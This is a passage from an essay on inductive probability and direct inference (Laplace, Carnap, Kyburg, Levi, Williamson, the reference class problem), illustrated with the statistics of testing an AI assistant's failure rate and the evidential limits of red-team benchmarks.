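With 10 failures in 1,000 prompts, Laplace's rule gives 11/1,002, or 1.10%. If the evaluators keep γ at 1/2 but use λ = 20, they get 20/1,020, or 1.96%. The second figure is nearly double the observed frequency because the evaluators have in effect added ten imaginary failures to the ten real ones.

A prior probability of 1/2 is hard to defend here because companies rarely release assistants that fail half the time. Keynes similarly asked whether every statement in Arabic has a probability of 1/2 for people who know no Arabic. If earlier versions of the assistant failed on about one prompt in a hundred, γ = 0.01 is more sensible, and both values of λ then give 1.00%.

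The closest group to the Portuguese coding question is the five non-English coding prompts, all of which passed. With λ = 2, the probability of failure is 1/7, or 14%, if γ = 1/2, and 0.02/7, or 0.3%, if γ = 0.01.

| λ | γ | All prompts (10 failures in 1,000) | Non-English coding prompts (0 in 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none needed | 1.00% | 0% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1.10% | 14.3% |
| 20 | 1/2 | 1.96% | 40.0% |
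| 2 | 0.01 | 1.00% | 0.29% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 1.00% | 0.80% |

At least within this range, the choice of λ and γ doesn't change any decision that depends on the overall failure rate. But the estimate for the five prompts depends almost entirely on the prior. The evaluators could take γ from the other 995 prompts, which failed about 1% of the time, or from the English coding prompts, which failed 4.1% of the time. Carnap's rule doesn't determine which group to use, and this is one form of the reference class problem.

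### A test with no failures

If the assistant had passed all 1,000 prompts, *k* would be 0 and the rule would give λγ/(*n* + λ), so any risk it assigned to the next prompt would come from the imaginary failures in the prior. Laplace's rule has one imaginary failure and gives 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. The statistician Harold Jeffreys wanted a prior that leads to the same conclusions whatever scale is used to measure the failure rate. His prior gives more weight than Laplace's to rates near 0 and near 1. It has half an imaginary failure and gives 0.5/1,001, or about 0.05%. With λ = 2 and γ = 0.01, the rule gives 0.02/1,002, or about 0.002%.

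Testers often report a different number, the 95% upper bound, which is about 3/*n* when there are no failures, or 0.3% here. If the true failure rate were above 0.3%, a test of 1,000 independent prompts would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. The bound isn't the probability that the next prompt will fail, and an evaluator who quotes it as one will usually overstate the risk. However, people who assume Laplace's uniform prior should also be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. With Jeffreys's prior, the corresponding limit is about 0.19%.

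So 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.3% don't contradict each other. The first two are probabilities of failure on the next prompt under different priors, and the third is a limit on the failure rate.

A company usually cares about more than one further prompt. Under the uniform prior, the probability that the next *N* uses are all free of failures is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *N* + 1).

The probability that a run of prompts all pass is the product of each prompt's probability of passing, given that the earlier ones passed. The next prompt passes with probability 1,001/1,002. If it does, there have been 1,001 passes, and the prompt after that passes with probability 1,002/1,003. When these fractions are multiplied, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The probability that the next 1,000 uses all pass is therefore 1,001/2,001, or almost exactly one half. For 400,000 uses, a month's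 traffic, it is about 0.25%.

The evaluators are unsure of the failure rate, and every further pass is evidence that it is low. Calculating the chance of 1,000 more passes as (1,001/1,002)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 37%, would be a mistake because it treats the rate as known to be 1 in 1,002. Under Jeffreys's prior, the chance is about 71%, so the answer also depends a good deal on the prior.

### Rare failures

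A clean test is weakest as evidence about failures that would seldom show up in a test of that size. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how weak this evidence is for red-team evaluations, in which people try to get harmful answers out of a model. Kaur took 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, and compared the hypothesis that a model produces a certain kind of harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts with the hypothesis that it does so once in 2,000.

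The probability that all 520 answers will be harmless is 59% if the rate is 0.001 and 77% if it is 0.0005. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, where a ratio of 1 would favor neither rate. Someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely should lower her confidence in the higher one from 50% to about 44%. Kaur calculates that 1,386 harmless answers in a row would halve the odds of the higher rate and 4,602 would cut them to a tenth.

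The ratio is close to 1 partly because the two rates are close. Kaur chose rates that differ by a factor of two because safety reports most often claim a halving. But even if the alternative to 0.001 is a rate of one in a million, the ratio for 520 clean prompts is about 0.59, and confidence in the higher rate falls only from 50% to 37%.

For more common harms, the same benchmark works well. If the question is whether the rate is 1% or 0.5%, 520 prompts without a harmful answer reduce the odds of the higher rate by a factor of almost 14. Even a test with one harmful answer favours the lower rate, because at a 1% rate we would expect about five. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

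All of these figures assume that the prompts are approximately independent trials. Benchmarks often contain families of prompts written from the same template, and a model that handles one member of a family is likely to handle the others. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average size of a family and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 274 independent ones. The correction is approximate, but similar prompts always make a clean result easier to get by luck. Kaur also extends the calculation to testers who adapt their prompts as they go, counting each whole campaign as one unit of evidence.

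Software engineers faced this problem long before there were language models to test. Aviation standards require the most critical systems to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, which is more than 100,000 years. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing alone could not establish such a rate for software. Their reasoning matches the formula for clean runs. After a failure-free period of operation, and with no other evidence, the chance of getting through another period of the same length is only about a half.

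Engineers have other evidence, such as how carefully a team wrote and reviewed the program, but they can rarely turn it into a full prior distribution. Littlewood, Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and others responded with *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the beliefs she is willing to defend. The method then finds, among all the priors consistent with those beliefs, the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

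Suppose an evaluator is 90% confident before the 1,000-prompt test that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and has no opinion about how the other 10% is distributed. If the test produces no failures, the highest probability of failure she could then assign to the next prompt is 0.014%. This figure comes from the most pessimistic prior that fits her stated belief, which puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the 10% at about 1.1 in 1,000. Putting the 10% on much higher rates would lower the figure, because the test result would almost rule those rates out.

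This is about a seventh of what Laplace's rule gives, even though the method is conservative, because a uniform prior gives a 0.01% probability to rates of 1 in 10,000 or less, while this evaluator started at 90%. If she had been 50% confident, the limit would have been 0.038%. The method protects her against unfounded assumptions about the part of the prior she did not specify, but someone still has to justify the 90%, and 1,000 clean prompts provide little evidence for it.

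### Is λ arbitrary?

The most common criticism of Carnap is that nothing determines λ. Carnap agreed that logic doesn't. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a scientist could change his inductive method as he might change a saw or an automobile, and for similar reasons. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach objected that this undermines the idea of an inductive logic. If we are supposed to learn from experience which λ works, we need to justify the standard by which we judge that it works, and an inductive logic was meant to provide such justifications.

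I. J. Good suggested spreading one's confidence over several values of λ, which makes the choice less arbitrary in practice. The data can then support some values over others, although the initial spread is still a choice. Wakker's reading also gives people a basis for debating the choice, because an evaluator who chooses λ = 500 has to explain why her prior evidence is equivalent to 500 tested prompts.

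With a long enough record, the choice of λ and γ hardly matters. The distance between the rule's answer and the observed frequency is λ/(*n* + λ) times the distance between γ and that frequency, and this shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. But this does not help with five prompts, and it helps less than it seems to with a test of 1,000 with no failures, where moving from λ = 2 to λ = 1 halves the estimated risk. Both estimates are close to zero, but a company with 400,000 prompts a month would expect about 400 failures with λ = 2 and 200 with λ = 1.

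Keynes had a more technical complaint about Laplace's rule. The derivation assumes that the probability of the event is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, yet the rule gives a probability of exactly 1/2 before any observations. Keynes thought this was a contradiction. The two are consistent if the unknown quantity is a frequency and the 1/2 is a degree of belief, since 1/2 is the average of the frequencies one considers possible. Zabell notes that the version with a finite urn avoids the difficulty because the only unknown is the share of balls, which is not a probability. Keynes's doubts about treating all the shares as equally likely are harder to answer.

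### Universal laws

Under Carnap's rule with positive λ and a γ strictly between 0 and 1, the probability that the assistant will never fail in an endless sequence of uses is zero, however many tests it has passed. Many philosophers have considered this a fatal defect, because scientists seem to gain confidence in laws without exceptions. Zabell traces the objection to at least 1842, when the German philosopher J. J. Fries raised it.

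One response is to accept the result. The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan wrote in 1838 that no finite experience could make it at all probable that the future will match the past for all time. Carnap thought that people can manage without probabilities for laws, since an engineer building a bridge needs the laws of mechanics to hold only for that bridge. Groves likewise argues that inductive logic can succeed without formalising assumptions about universal laws. This is a good answer for someone who only wants to predict the next prompt, but it is less satisfying for a physicist.

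The other response is to change the prior. A uniform prior gives zero probability to the hypothesis that the failure rate is exactly zero, so no evidence can support it. In 1919 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving such hypotheses some probability from the start. Suppose an evaluator puts 1% on "the assistant never fails" and spreads the other 99% evenly over all failure rates. After 1,000 passes, her confidence that it never fails will be 91%.

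Her confidence is surprisingly high for a test of 1,000 prompts, and it depends on how she spread the 99%. She had put nearly all of it on failure rates that the clean test made very unlikely. If she had instead put all of it on a rate of one in a million, her confidence that the assistant never fails would have stayed at about 1%, because the test would come out clean 99.9% of the time at that rate. The change of prior makes it possible to confirm a law, but a finite test still can't distinguish a law from a very good approximation to one.

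The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka built this idea into inductive logic in the 1960s. His systems assign a positive prior probability to each statement about which kinds of case exist. He added a second number, α (alpha), which controls how much evidence it takes to make a generalisation probable. Carnap's λ-continuum is the limiting case in which α is infinite. In Hintikka's systems, the prediction for an outcome can depend on how many different kinds have turned up so far, as well as on how often that outcome has occurred. This is incompatible with Johnson's postulate, so Hintikka and his followers had to weaken the postulate.

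### Similar outcomes

Johnson's postulate also conflicts with reasoning by analogy. Suppose two assistants each answer 1,000 prompts without a serious error, but one makes no errors at all and the other makes 200 minor ones. Most people would expect a serious error sooner from the second assistant. Under the postulate, if both have the same priors, the probability of a serious error on the next prompt must be the same for both, because each has made zero serious errors in 1,000 answers.

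Johnson's postulate also makes no use of information about how varied the observed cases are, a criticism that Zabell attributes to Good. For example, ten failures from one bug suggest that there are few other bugs to find. If they come from ten different bugs, there are probably more. Good estimated the probability that the next case will be of a new kind as the share of cases so far whose kind has appeared exactly once. With ten failures in 1,000 prompts, this estimate is zero if they all come from one bug and 1% if they come from ten different bugs.

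The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a repair that keeps exchangeability but gives up the postulate. In his example, after a wheel of fortune stops at one place, it becomes more likely to stop nearby on the next spin. He obtained this effect by averaging several of Carnap's rules whose priors favour different parts of the wheel. Huttegger points out that the influence of similarity fades here, as it does under partial exchangeability.

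Ilkka Niiniluoto, Theo Kuipers and others wanted the influence to last, so they gave up exchangeability as well. In their systems, the count for one outcome can permanently affect the prediction for another. As a result, the predictions may never converge to the observed frequencies. Huttegger thinks this can be appropriate where real and persistent dependencies exist between outcomes. He is more troubled that nobody has made clear what symmetry assumptions these systems rest on, which makes them look ad hoc. Skyrms's repair is probably sufficient for an evaluator with a lot of data, but if she has only a little, the prediction depends on her own judgement of how similar the outcomes are.

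### Grue and the choice of predicates

In the 1940s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a different objection to inductive logic. In the best-known version of his argument, an object is *grue* if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald that people have examined so far is both green and grue. If we apply Carnap's rule to "green", we should expect the first emerald examined after the date to be green, but if we apply it to "grue", we should expect that emerald to be blue.

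The same trick works on a test. Say that an answer is a *pail* if it is one of the 1,000 tested answers and passes, or if it is any other answer and fails. The test produced 990 pails, so by Laplace's rule the probability that the next answer is a pail is 991/1,002, or 98.9%. But the next answer isn't one of the tested 1,000, so it is a pail only if it fails, and the rule therefore gives it a 98.9% probability of failing.

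Groves separates two objections drawn from examples like these. The first is that Carnap's systems can't express the difference between predicates that we may project into the future and predicates that we may not. He replies that exchangeability is one way to express it, because a person who treats passes as exchangeable usually can't treat pails as exchangeable too. Suppose she did both. Given the earlier results, a pass on the last tested prompt would have to be as probable as a pass on the next prompt, because passes are exchangeable, and as probable as a failure on the next prompt, because pails are exchangeable. The next prompt would then have a 1/2 probability of failure whatever the earlier results were, so she could accept both symmetries only if she refused to learn from the test.

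The second objection is that the logic doesn't show why we should project "pass" and not "pail". Groves concedes this but thinks the objection demands too much, since no other theory has justified such a choice either and Carnap's programme was never meant to. That seems a fair defence of Carnap, but it means the evaluators need a reason from outside the rule to trust "pass", such as the fact that nothing about the assistant changes when the thousandth test ends.

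Ordinary predicates also cause trouble, because the probability c\* gives depends on which of them the language includes. In the 1,000-prompt test, c\* gives a failure probability of 11/1,002, or 1.10%, if failure is the only property in the language. If the language also includes "coding" and "English", there are eight kinds of case, four of them failures, and c\* gives 14/1,008, or 1.39%, for the same assistant and the same answers. Carnap first responded by requiring the language to contain every property that the cases have, which nobody could achieve for a real science. He later required instead that adding new families of predicates leave the existing probabilities unchanged.

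The effect can be large when a test has no failures. Suppose one team marks answers only as pass or fail, while another distinguishes ten kinds of failure, and both use c\*. After 1,000 passes, the first team's probability of failure is 1/1,002, or 0.1%. The second team's is 10/1,011, or 1%, because it started with one imaginary failure of each kind. The second team can avoid this by first choosing λ and γ for failure as a whole and then dividing the single imaginary failure among the ten kinds. The number of kinds then doesn't affect the total probability of failure. But the team now has to judge how probable failure was before the test, which Carnap had originally hoped to settle by counting kinds.

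## Direct inference and what defeats it

The statistical syllogism can give one prompt two different probabilities, because it leaves out whatever else the evaluators know about the prompt. A third premise is meant to prevent this. If the frequency of failure in class *R* is *r*, case *c* belongs to *R*, and nothing else known about *c* bears on whether it fails, then the probability that *c* fails is *r*.

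An evaluator who treats the cases as exchangeable gets this conclusion from mathematics alone. Many philosophers want a principle that also guides people who don't start with a complete set of probabilities, and they disagree about what those people need to know.

A test only estimates the frequency in the first premise, and the estimate depends on the grading as well as the sample size. If the graders in the 1,000-prompt test wrongly fail 0.5% of good answers, about five of the ten failures should have passed, and the true failure rate in the sample is about 0.5%.

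The second premise is in tension with the first. The evaluators have their best figures for last month's prompts, and the next prompt isn't one of them. They could choose a class that does contain it, such as all the prompts this version of the assistant will ever receive. But many of those prompts haven't been sent yet, so the evaluators know less about the failure rate in that class.

The third premise is the hardest to make precise. Evaluators always know something else about a prompt, such as when it arrived and how long it is, so whether the premise holds depends on what "bears on" means. If it means that the probability of failure, given everything the evaluator knows about the prompt, is still *r*, then the premise already states the conclusion, and the argument is no use to someone who doesn't yet have a probability.

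Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* sets out two rules, based on Hans Reichenbach's work, that avoid this circle. Under the first, if you are justified in believing that the frequency of failure in *R* is *r* and that *c* belongs to *R*, you have a *defeasible* reason to believe that the probability that *c* fails is *r*. A defeasible reason is a good reason that further information can cancel. The second rule cancels this reason if you are also justified in believing that *c* belongs to a narrower class within *R* where the frequency is different. So if the evaluators learn that the next prompt asks for help with code, the 4% failure rate among coding prompts defeats the inference to 1%.

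An evaluator can apply these rules without already having a probability for the case. But an inference can go undefeated because nobody looked for a defeater. If the evaluators never recorded which users attached a file, they have no failure rate for prompts with attachments, so they would still infer a 1% chance of failure for such a prompt even if half of those prompts fail.

### Known frequencies and known chances

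Reichenbach's advice was to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. In 1980 the American philosopher David Lewis proposed a different version of direct inference, the *Principal Principle*, which starts from the physical chance of a single event:

P(*A* | *X* and *E*) = *x*.

Here *X* is the statement that the chance of *A* at a certain time is *x*, P stands for a reasonable person's probabilities before she has any evidence, and *E* is any other evidence that is *admissible*. Lewis never defined "admissible" precisely, but he counted facts about the past, up to that time, as admissible. The standard example of inadmissible evidence is a reliable crystal ball that shows how the event turns out.

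Suppose the evaluators run a single prompt 10,000 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and the assistant fails 400 times. They have good evidence that this prompt has a 4% chance of failure on each run, and by the Principal Principle they should be about 4% confident that the next run will fail. They can ignore the fact that the prompt is in Portuguese, because the chance already includes any difference the language makes. But seeing the user's angry reply to the next answer would defeat the inference, because the reply is evidence about whether that run failed.

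The Principal Principle avoids the choice of a reference class, but it requires knowing the chance, which people often don't. If the company removed all randomness from the assistant, so that it always gave the same answer to the same prompt, each prompt's chance of failure would be either 0 or 1. An evaluator who doesn't know which can only average the two, weighted by how probable she considers each, and the result is the probability she started with. Under the frequency version, she would still get 1%.

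### Petersen the Swede

In the 1970s the philosophers Henry Kyburg and Isaac Levi argued about which of these two kinds of knowledge direct inference needs. Suppose you know that 90% of Swedes are Protestants, and all you know about Petersen is that he is a Swede. How confident should you be that he is a Protestant?

Kyburg's answer was 0.9. He did require Petersen to be a random member of the class of Swedes, but by this he meant something about your knowledge, not about how anyone chose Petersen. Petersen is random, relative to what you know, if you don't know of another class he belongs to whose frequency gives a competing answer. (Kyburg had detailed rules for deciding when one class competes with another.)

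Levi thought that you didn't have to believe to degree 0.9 that Petersen is a Protestant. You don't know how Petersen came to your attention, so even if you know of no bias towards Catholics, you can't rule one out. For Levi, you can reach 0.9 by direct inference only if you know that Petersen was selected by a procedure that had a 90% chance of selecting a Protestant. Otherwise, it can be rational to have no exact degree of belief.

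If the evaluators draw an untested prompt by lottery from last month's pool, Kyburg and Levi would both use the pool's failure rate as the probability that it fails. The lottery gives every prompt the same chance of selection, so the chance of drawing a failure equals the frequency of failures in the pool. If a colleague instead forwards an untested prompt from the same pool without explaining why he picked it, Kyburg would still use the pool's failure rate, as long as the evaluators know nothing that sets this prompt apart. Levi would point out that the colleague may have picked it because it looked difficult. The next prompt from a user raises the same issue, since nobody knows the chance that users' habits will produce a failing prompt.

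Levi's requirement would rule out much of what people ordinarily do with frequencies. A doctor who quotes a survival rate, for example, didn't draw her patient by lottery. Kyburg also doubted that the requirement was stable. In *Levi, Petersen, and Direct Inference*, he acknowledges that if someone draws Petersen at random from Swedes, we can combine the procedure with the 90% frequency and conclude that the chance is 0.9. But he argues that applying this principle generally leads to trivial results. This might happen because anyone drawn by lottery also has a home town and a job, and if you needed to know the chances for people of exactly that description, you could often say only that the probability is between 0 and 1.

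Levi's second objection was that Kyburg's method violates *conditionalization*, the standard rule for learning. Under this rule, your new probability for something after you learn *E* should equal your old probability for it given *E*. Suppose Petersen lives in Malmö, where the share of Protestants is 85%, 91% or 95%, and you don't know which. Kyburg would keep the precise figure of 90% for Swedes as long as it falls inside the range for Malmö.

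1. With all three shares possible, the range is 85% to 95%, so the answer is 90%.
2. If you learn that the share isn't 95%, the range is 85% to 91%, and the answer is still 90%. By conditionalization, your probabilities for 85% and 91% must then average out to 90%, so you must have considered 91% five times as probable as 85%.
3. If you learn instead that the share isn't 91%, the range is 85% to 95%, and the answer is again 90%. So you must have considered 85% and 95% equally probable.
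4. The three shares therefore had probabilities in the ratio 1:5:1. But the average is then (85 + 5 × 91 + 95)/7, or about 90.7%, which contradicts the first answer.

Kyburg was prepared to give up conditionalization in such cases. Most Bayesians, who model degrees of belief as probabilities and update them by conditionalization, would sooner reject his method.

Kyburg's position is reasonable for someone who has to act now and knows only the frequency. Levi's seems better for a published test result, because readers can ask how the evaluators selected the cases, and an evaluator who doesn't know can often find out.

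### A promise of dinner

In 2018 Christian Wallmann and James Hawthorne argued that Bayesian direct inference has a more general problem, because seemingly harmless remarks defeat it. *Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference* (2020) analyses their main example. Maria is watching a game of dice. The chance that two fair dice add up to seven is 1/6, so that is her probability for the next throw. Then John tells her that he will buy her dinner tonight if and only if the next throw is a seven.

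Suppose Maria had thought there was a 10% probability that John would buy her dinner, whatever the dice did. Imagine 600 evenings that match her expectations:

| | John buys dinner | John doesn't buy dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | 10 | 90 |
| Not seven | 50 | 450 |

John's statement rules out the 90 evenings with a seven and no dinner, and the 50 with dinner and no seven. Ten of the remaining 460 have a seven, so Maria's probability of a seven falls from 1/6 to about 2%. In general, if her earlier probability of dinner was *d*, her new probability of a seven is *d*/(5 − 4*d*). If she had been 90% confident of dinner, her new probability of a seven would be 64%. The probability stays at 1/6 only if *d* was 1/2.

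This seems absurd. Nobody should bet differently on fair dice because of an offer of dinner.

One reply is that the calculation misdescribes what Maria learned. She learned that John had made a promise, and that he will look at the dice before deciding whether to pay. The calculation includes only the information that dinner and a seven will either both happen or both fail to happen. John was just as likely to make the promise whether or not the next throw was going to be a seven, so the promise is no evidence about the dice. Maria's probability of a seven stays at 1/6, and her probability of dinner moves to 1/6. Wallmann and Hawthorne consider this reply themselves, using a causal "if" instead of a purely logical one. The reply handles the dinner example well.

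Sometimes, though, people do learn only the bare logical connection. Suppose an evaluator thinks a certain prompt had a 1% probability of failing last night and the server had a 10% probability of restarting, and she considers the two independent. A colleague who has seen the logs then tells her only that the prompt failed if and only if the server restarted. Both probabilities now drop to about 0.11%. The change looks sensible here, because if two improbable events either both happened or both didn't, most likely neither did.

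Wallmann and Hawthorne disagree about what their results show. Hawthorne thinks that such information should defeat direct inference and that the Bayesian calculation is therefore right. Wallmann thinks the known chance should prevail, especially when the other probability rests on no evidence, and he concludes that the Bayesian account of direct inference fails.

Another possible reply is that ordinary probability theory is the wrong tool. It assigns probabilities to events, but nothing in its structure marks one of those events as "the chance of a seven is 1/6". Gyenis and Wronski (2019), in *The ubiquitous defeaters*, argued that the problem should not worry anyone, partly because almost any information is a defeater in the ordinary theory. Suppose a person's evidence leaves seven equally probable possibilities, and the event happens in three of them. Then fewer than 1% of all propositions,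 if learned, would leave its probability at exactly 3/7. This count includes many arbitrary propositions that nobody would assert, so it doesn't show that people run into defeaters all the time.

Gyenis and Wronski also tried a richer theory, in which some events explicitly concern the probabilities of others. At first it seemed to model the dinner example naturally. In their later version, *Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference*, they find that the problem remains, because the formula *d*/(5 − 4*d*) holds in the richer theory too. The example had worked only because it set Maria's probability of dinner at 1/2. Their proof covers any theory that assigns probabilities to events, whatever else it contains. They suggest that modeling direct inference with conditional probabilities at all may be a mistake.

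The same algebra works in reverse. If the dinner is independent of the dice, and we insist that John's statement is harmless, then Maria must have given dinner a probability of 1/2. Hawthorne, Landes and colleagues, in *The Principal Principle Implies the Principle of Indifference*, use similar reasoning to argue that anyone who accepts Lewis's principle must also accept a version of the principle of indifference. Pettigrew (2017), in *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference*, replies that their argument relies on two conditions about admissibility, and that its force depends on how we interpret them. We can keep Lewis's principle without indifference by denying that the statement is harmless. There is good reason to deny it, because John could have offered pizza, sushi or a curry, and Maria can't give three exclusive possibilities a probability of 1/2 each.

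### Schurz's criticism and Williamson's answer

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz argued in 2019 that probabilistic accounts of induction fail, including those that rely on direct inference. In *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, Williamson (2022) agrees that the standard accounts fail but defends a non-standard one.

Williamson asks how confident we should be that Cheesewright, who is 21, will develop a cough within a year, when a random sample indicates that 17% of 21-year-olds do. Strictly subjective Bayesianism permits any answer because it permits any prior. Carnap's rule, with a prior probability of 1/2, permits anything from 0.17 to 0.5, depending on λ. Direct inference looks more promising because it requires an answer of about 0.17, but Williamson argues that the standard accounts can't use it.

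Suppose we also know that 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis get a cough. By Reichenbach's principle of the narrowest class, it seems that:

- If we know only that Cheesewright is 21, the probability is 0.17.
- If we learn that he has tuberculosis, it is 0.97.
- If we learn that he doesn't have tuberculosis, it is 0.17, since we have no separate figure for people of 21 without it.

These can't all be conditional probabilities from a single prior. If *s* is our probability that he has tuberculosis, the first figure must be a weighted average of the other two, so 0.17 = 0.97*s* + 0.17(1 − *s*). This is true only if *s* is zero, but he might have tuberculosis.

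The obvious solution is to reject the third figure. If people with tuberculosis cough more than average, those without it must cough less. If 1% of 21-year-olds have tuberculosis, the rate among the rest would be about 16.2%. Williamson objects that a mischief-maker could then defeat any direct inference by telling us, truthfully, that some set of factors makes a cough more likely and that not all of them apply to Cheesewright. We could no longer use the 17%, even though we could have guessed what he told us.

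A Bayesian can fairly answer that the probability should fall a little, and that the mischief-maker's news is weak evidence. But this doesn't address Williamson's main complaint, which is that how far the probability falls depends on the prior, so any result is permissible if any prior is.

The difficulty remains even when all the frequencies are known. In the 1,000-prompt test, 4% of coding prompts and 0.25% of the others (2 of 800) failed. Suppose the evaluator treats these as the true rates and knows nothing about the next prompt. Direct inference from the overall rate gives a 1% probability of failure. By the rules of probability, she can assign that probability only if she is 20% confident that the prompt asks for help with code. If a hunch makes her 50% confident of that, her probability of failure has to be about 2.1%. So a Bayesian must either constrain such hunches or let them override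 the known frequency.

Williamson thinks the Principal Principle does no better. Suppose the known chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7, and on weak evidence you give a probability of 0.3 that Fred's tumour will recur. You then learn that either both will happen or neither will. Since 0.7 and 0.3 sum to 1, "both" and "neither" must have been equally probable, so your probability of rain is now 1/2. Williamson holds that you should be allowed to stay above 1/2, because a known chance is much better evidence than a weakly supported guess. This is the dinner problem again, and a Bayesian who accepted the result there can accept it here.

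Williamson's solution is to stop treating beliefs given different bodies of evidence as conditional probabilities from a single prior. Each body of evidence gets a probability function of its own, so the three figures for Cheesewright no longer conflict. For the 1,000-prompt test, his method works like this:

1. The evaluator decides how confident she needs to be before she accepts a claim about the failure rate. This depends on what is at stake. Suppose she chooses 95%.
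2. She takes the test's 95% confidence interval, which was 0.5% to 1.8%.
3. About 95% of samples produce an interval that contains the true rate. By direct inference about her own sample, she is 95% confident that this interval does.
4. That meets her threshold, so she adds "the rate is between 0.5% and 1.8%" to her evidence.
5. By a second direct inference, her probability that the next prompt will fail must lie in the same range.
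6. Within that range, she chooses the least committal value, which is the one closest to 1/2. Her answer is 1.8%.

The last step applies the *maximum entropy principle*, that beliefs should be as non-committal as the evidence allows. If she had chosen a 99% threshold because more was at stake, her answer would have been about 2.1%. Many people will find it odd for a probability of failure to depend on the stakes. Williamson accepts this, along with some dependence on a person's language and interests.

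Schurz objected that this sort of account implicitly relies on a uniform prior. If a coin comes up heads 30 times in 100 throws, the method leads us to infer that its chance of heads is around 30%. But someone with good reason to think the coin fair might consider the result a fluke. Calculation supports his objection to some extent. A person who began 99.9% certain that the coin was fair, and spread the other 0.1% evenly over all possible biases, would still be about 70% confident that it was fair after this result. Williamson replies that evidence of fairness has to be taken into account, but that this doesn't require a prior. He leaves open what to infer in such cases. That is a significant gap for testers, who usually have some evidence of this kind, such as the record of an earlier version.

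Schurz also objected that starting from equal probabilities prevents learning, as it does with Carnap's function *m*†. The objection applies only to people who learn by conditionalization, which neither Williamson nor Kyburg requires.

If you give up conditionalization, a trader can offer you a series of trades on which you might lose money but can't gain any. Suppose you consider 17 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if Cheesewright gets a cough. The trader buys one from you at that price, waits for the result of a tuberculosis test, and then sells it back to you at whatever price you then consider fair. If the test is positive, you pay 97 cents and he makes 80. If it is negative, you pay 17 cents and he breaks even. Williamson defends his rules on the ground that they avoid other losses, such as the money that people should expect to lose in the long run if their beliefs don't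 match the known chances.

The method also gives a strange answer for the Portuguese coding question. The narrowest class with any data contains five prompts, all of which passed, and a standard 95% interval for its failure rate runs from 0 to about 52%. The value in that range closest to 1/2 is 1/2 itself, so the evaluator would have to be as unsure as if she had never tested the assistant, unless the figures for larger classes count as "more pertinent" than those for the narrowest one. Williamson does not settle when they do, but suggests that Kyburg's rules for choosing between classes could.

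## The reference class problem

In *The Logic of Chance*, the English logician John Venn asked how likely a man called John Smith was to live to sixty-one. Smith was a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. An insurer could use the death rate for Englishmen of fifty, or the much higher one for people with tuberculosis. Venn pointed out that anything has an indefinite number of attributes and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class.

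Venn also invented a harder version, in which living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten consumptives. Both statistics could be true, but they support opposite answers to whether Smith, a consumptive Englishman, should go there.

The Portuguese coding question is in the same position. It belongs to at least four classes for which the 1,000-prompt test has results:

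| Class | Prompts tested | Failures | Failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| Coding | 200 | 8 | 4% | 1.7% to 7.7% |
| Non-English | 100 | 1 | 1% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| Non-English coding | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 52% |

The intervals overlap, so some of the disagreement could be sampling error, but more testing would remove only that part.

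### One true probability, or the best guide?

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek separates a metaphysical question from an epistemic one. The metaphysical question is whether this prompt has a single probability of failing, or only a probability relative to each reference class. The epistemic question is which of these probabilities should guide someone's beliefs and decisions.

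Answering the first question may not help with the second. Even if this exact prompt has a physical chance of failure, say 7%, evaluators who have never run it don't know that chance and still have to choose among the frequencies in the table.

Philosophers have often considered the problem fatal to frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek argues that the rival views have the same problem in other forms. On the classical interpretation, a probability is a share of equally possible outcomes, so it depends on how you divide them up. If the outcomes are pass and fail, failure has a probability of 1/2, but if they are pass, minor error and serious error, it has a probability of 2/3. Logical probabilities depend on both the evidence and the language, which is why Carnap's c\* gave two answers for the same 1,000 results. A propensity, or physical tendency, belongs to a kind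 of set-up, and one run of the assistant is an instance of many kinds. A run described as "this prompt with these settings" might have a 7% chance of failure, but if the description includes the random numbers the software will use, the chance may be 0 or 1.

Some views avoid the problem. A subjectivist who allows any consistent set of beliefs never has to choose a reference class. But Hájek calls accounts like this "no-theory theories", because they don't make clear why probability should be a guide to life. If the subjectivist adds that beliefs should match known frequencies, she has to say which frequencies, and so has to choose a reference class after all.

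A similar dispute has come up in medicine. Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors should interpret probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients, partly to avoid such difficulties. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this misidentifies the issue, because a doctor still has to decide which objective considerations should inform the degree of belief. This seems right, since calling a probability of 4% a degree of belief doesn't explain why it should be 4% rather than 1%.

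Hájek thinks the metaphysical problem can be dissolved by treating conditional probability as the basic notion. On this view, a model has one probability of failure given that a prompt asks for code and another given that the prompt isn't in English, and neither is more real than the other. He concedes that the epistemic problem remains. Testers face this problem when they have to decide which probability to use for a particular prompt.

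### Narrow classes and homogeneous classes

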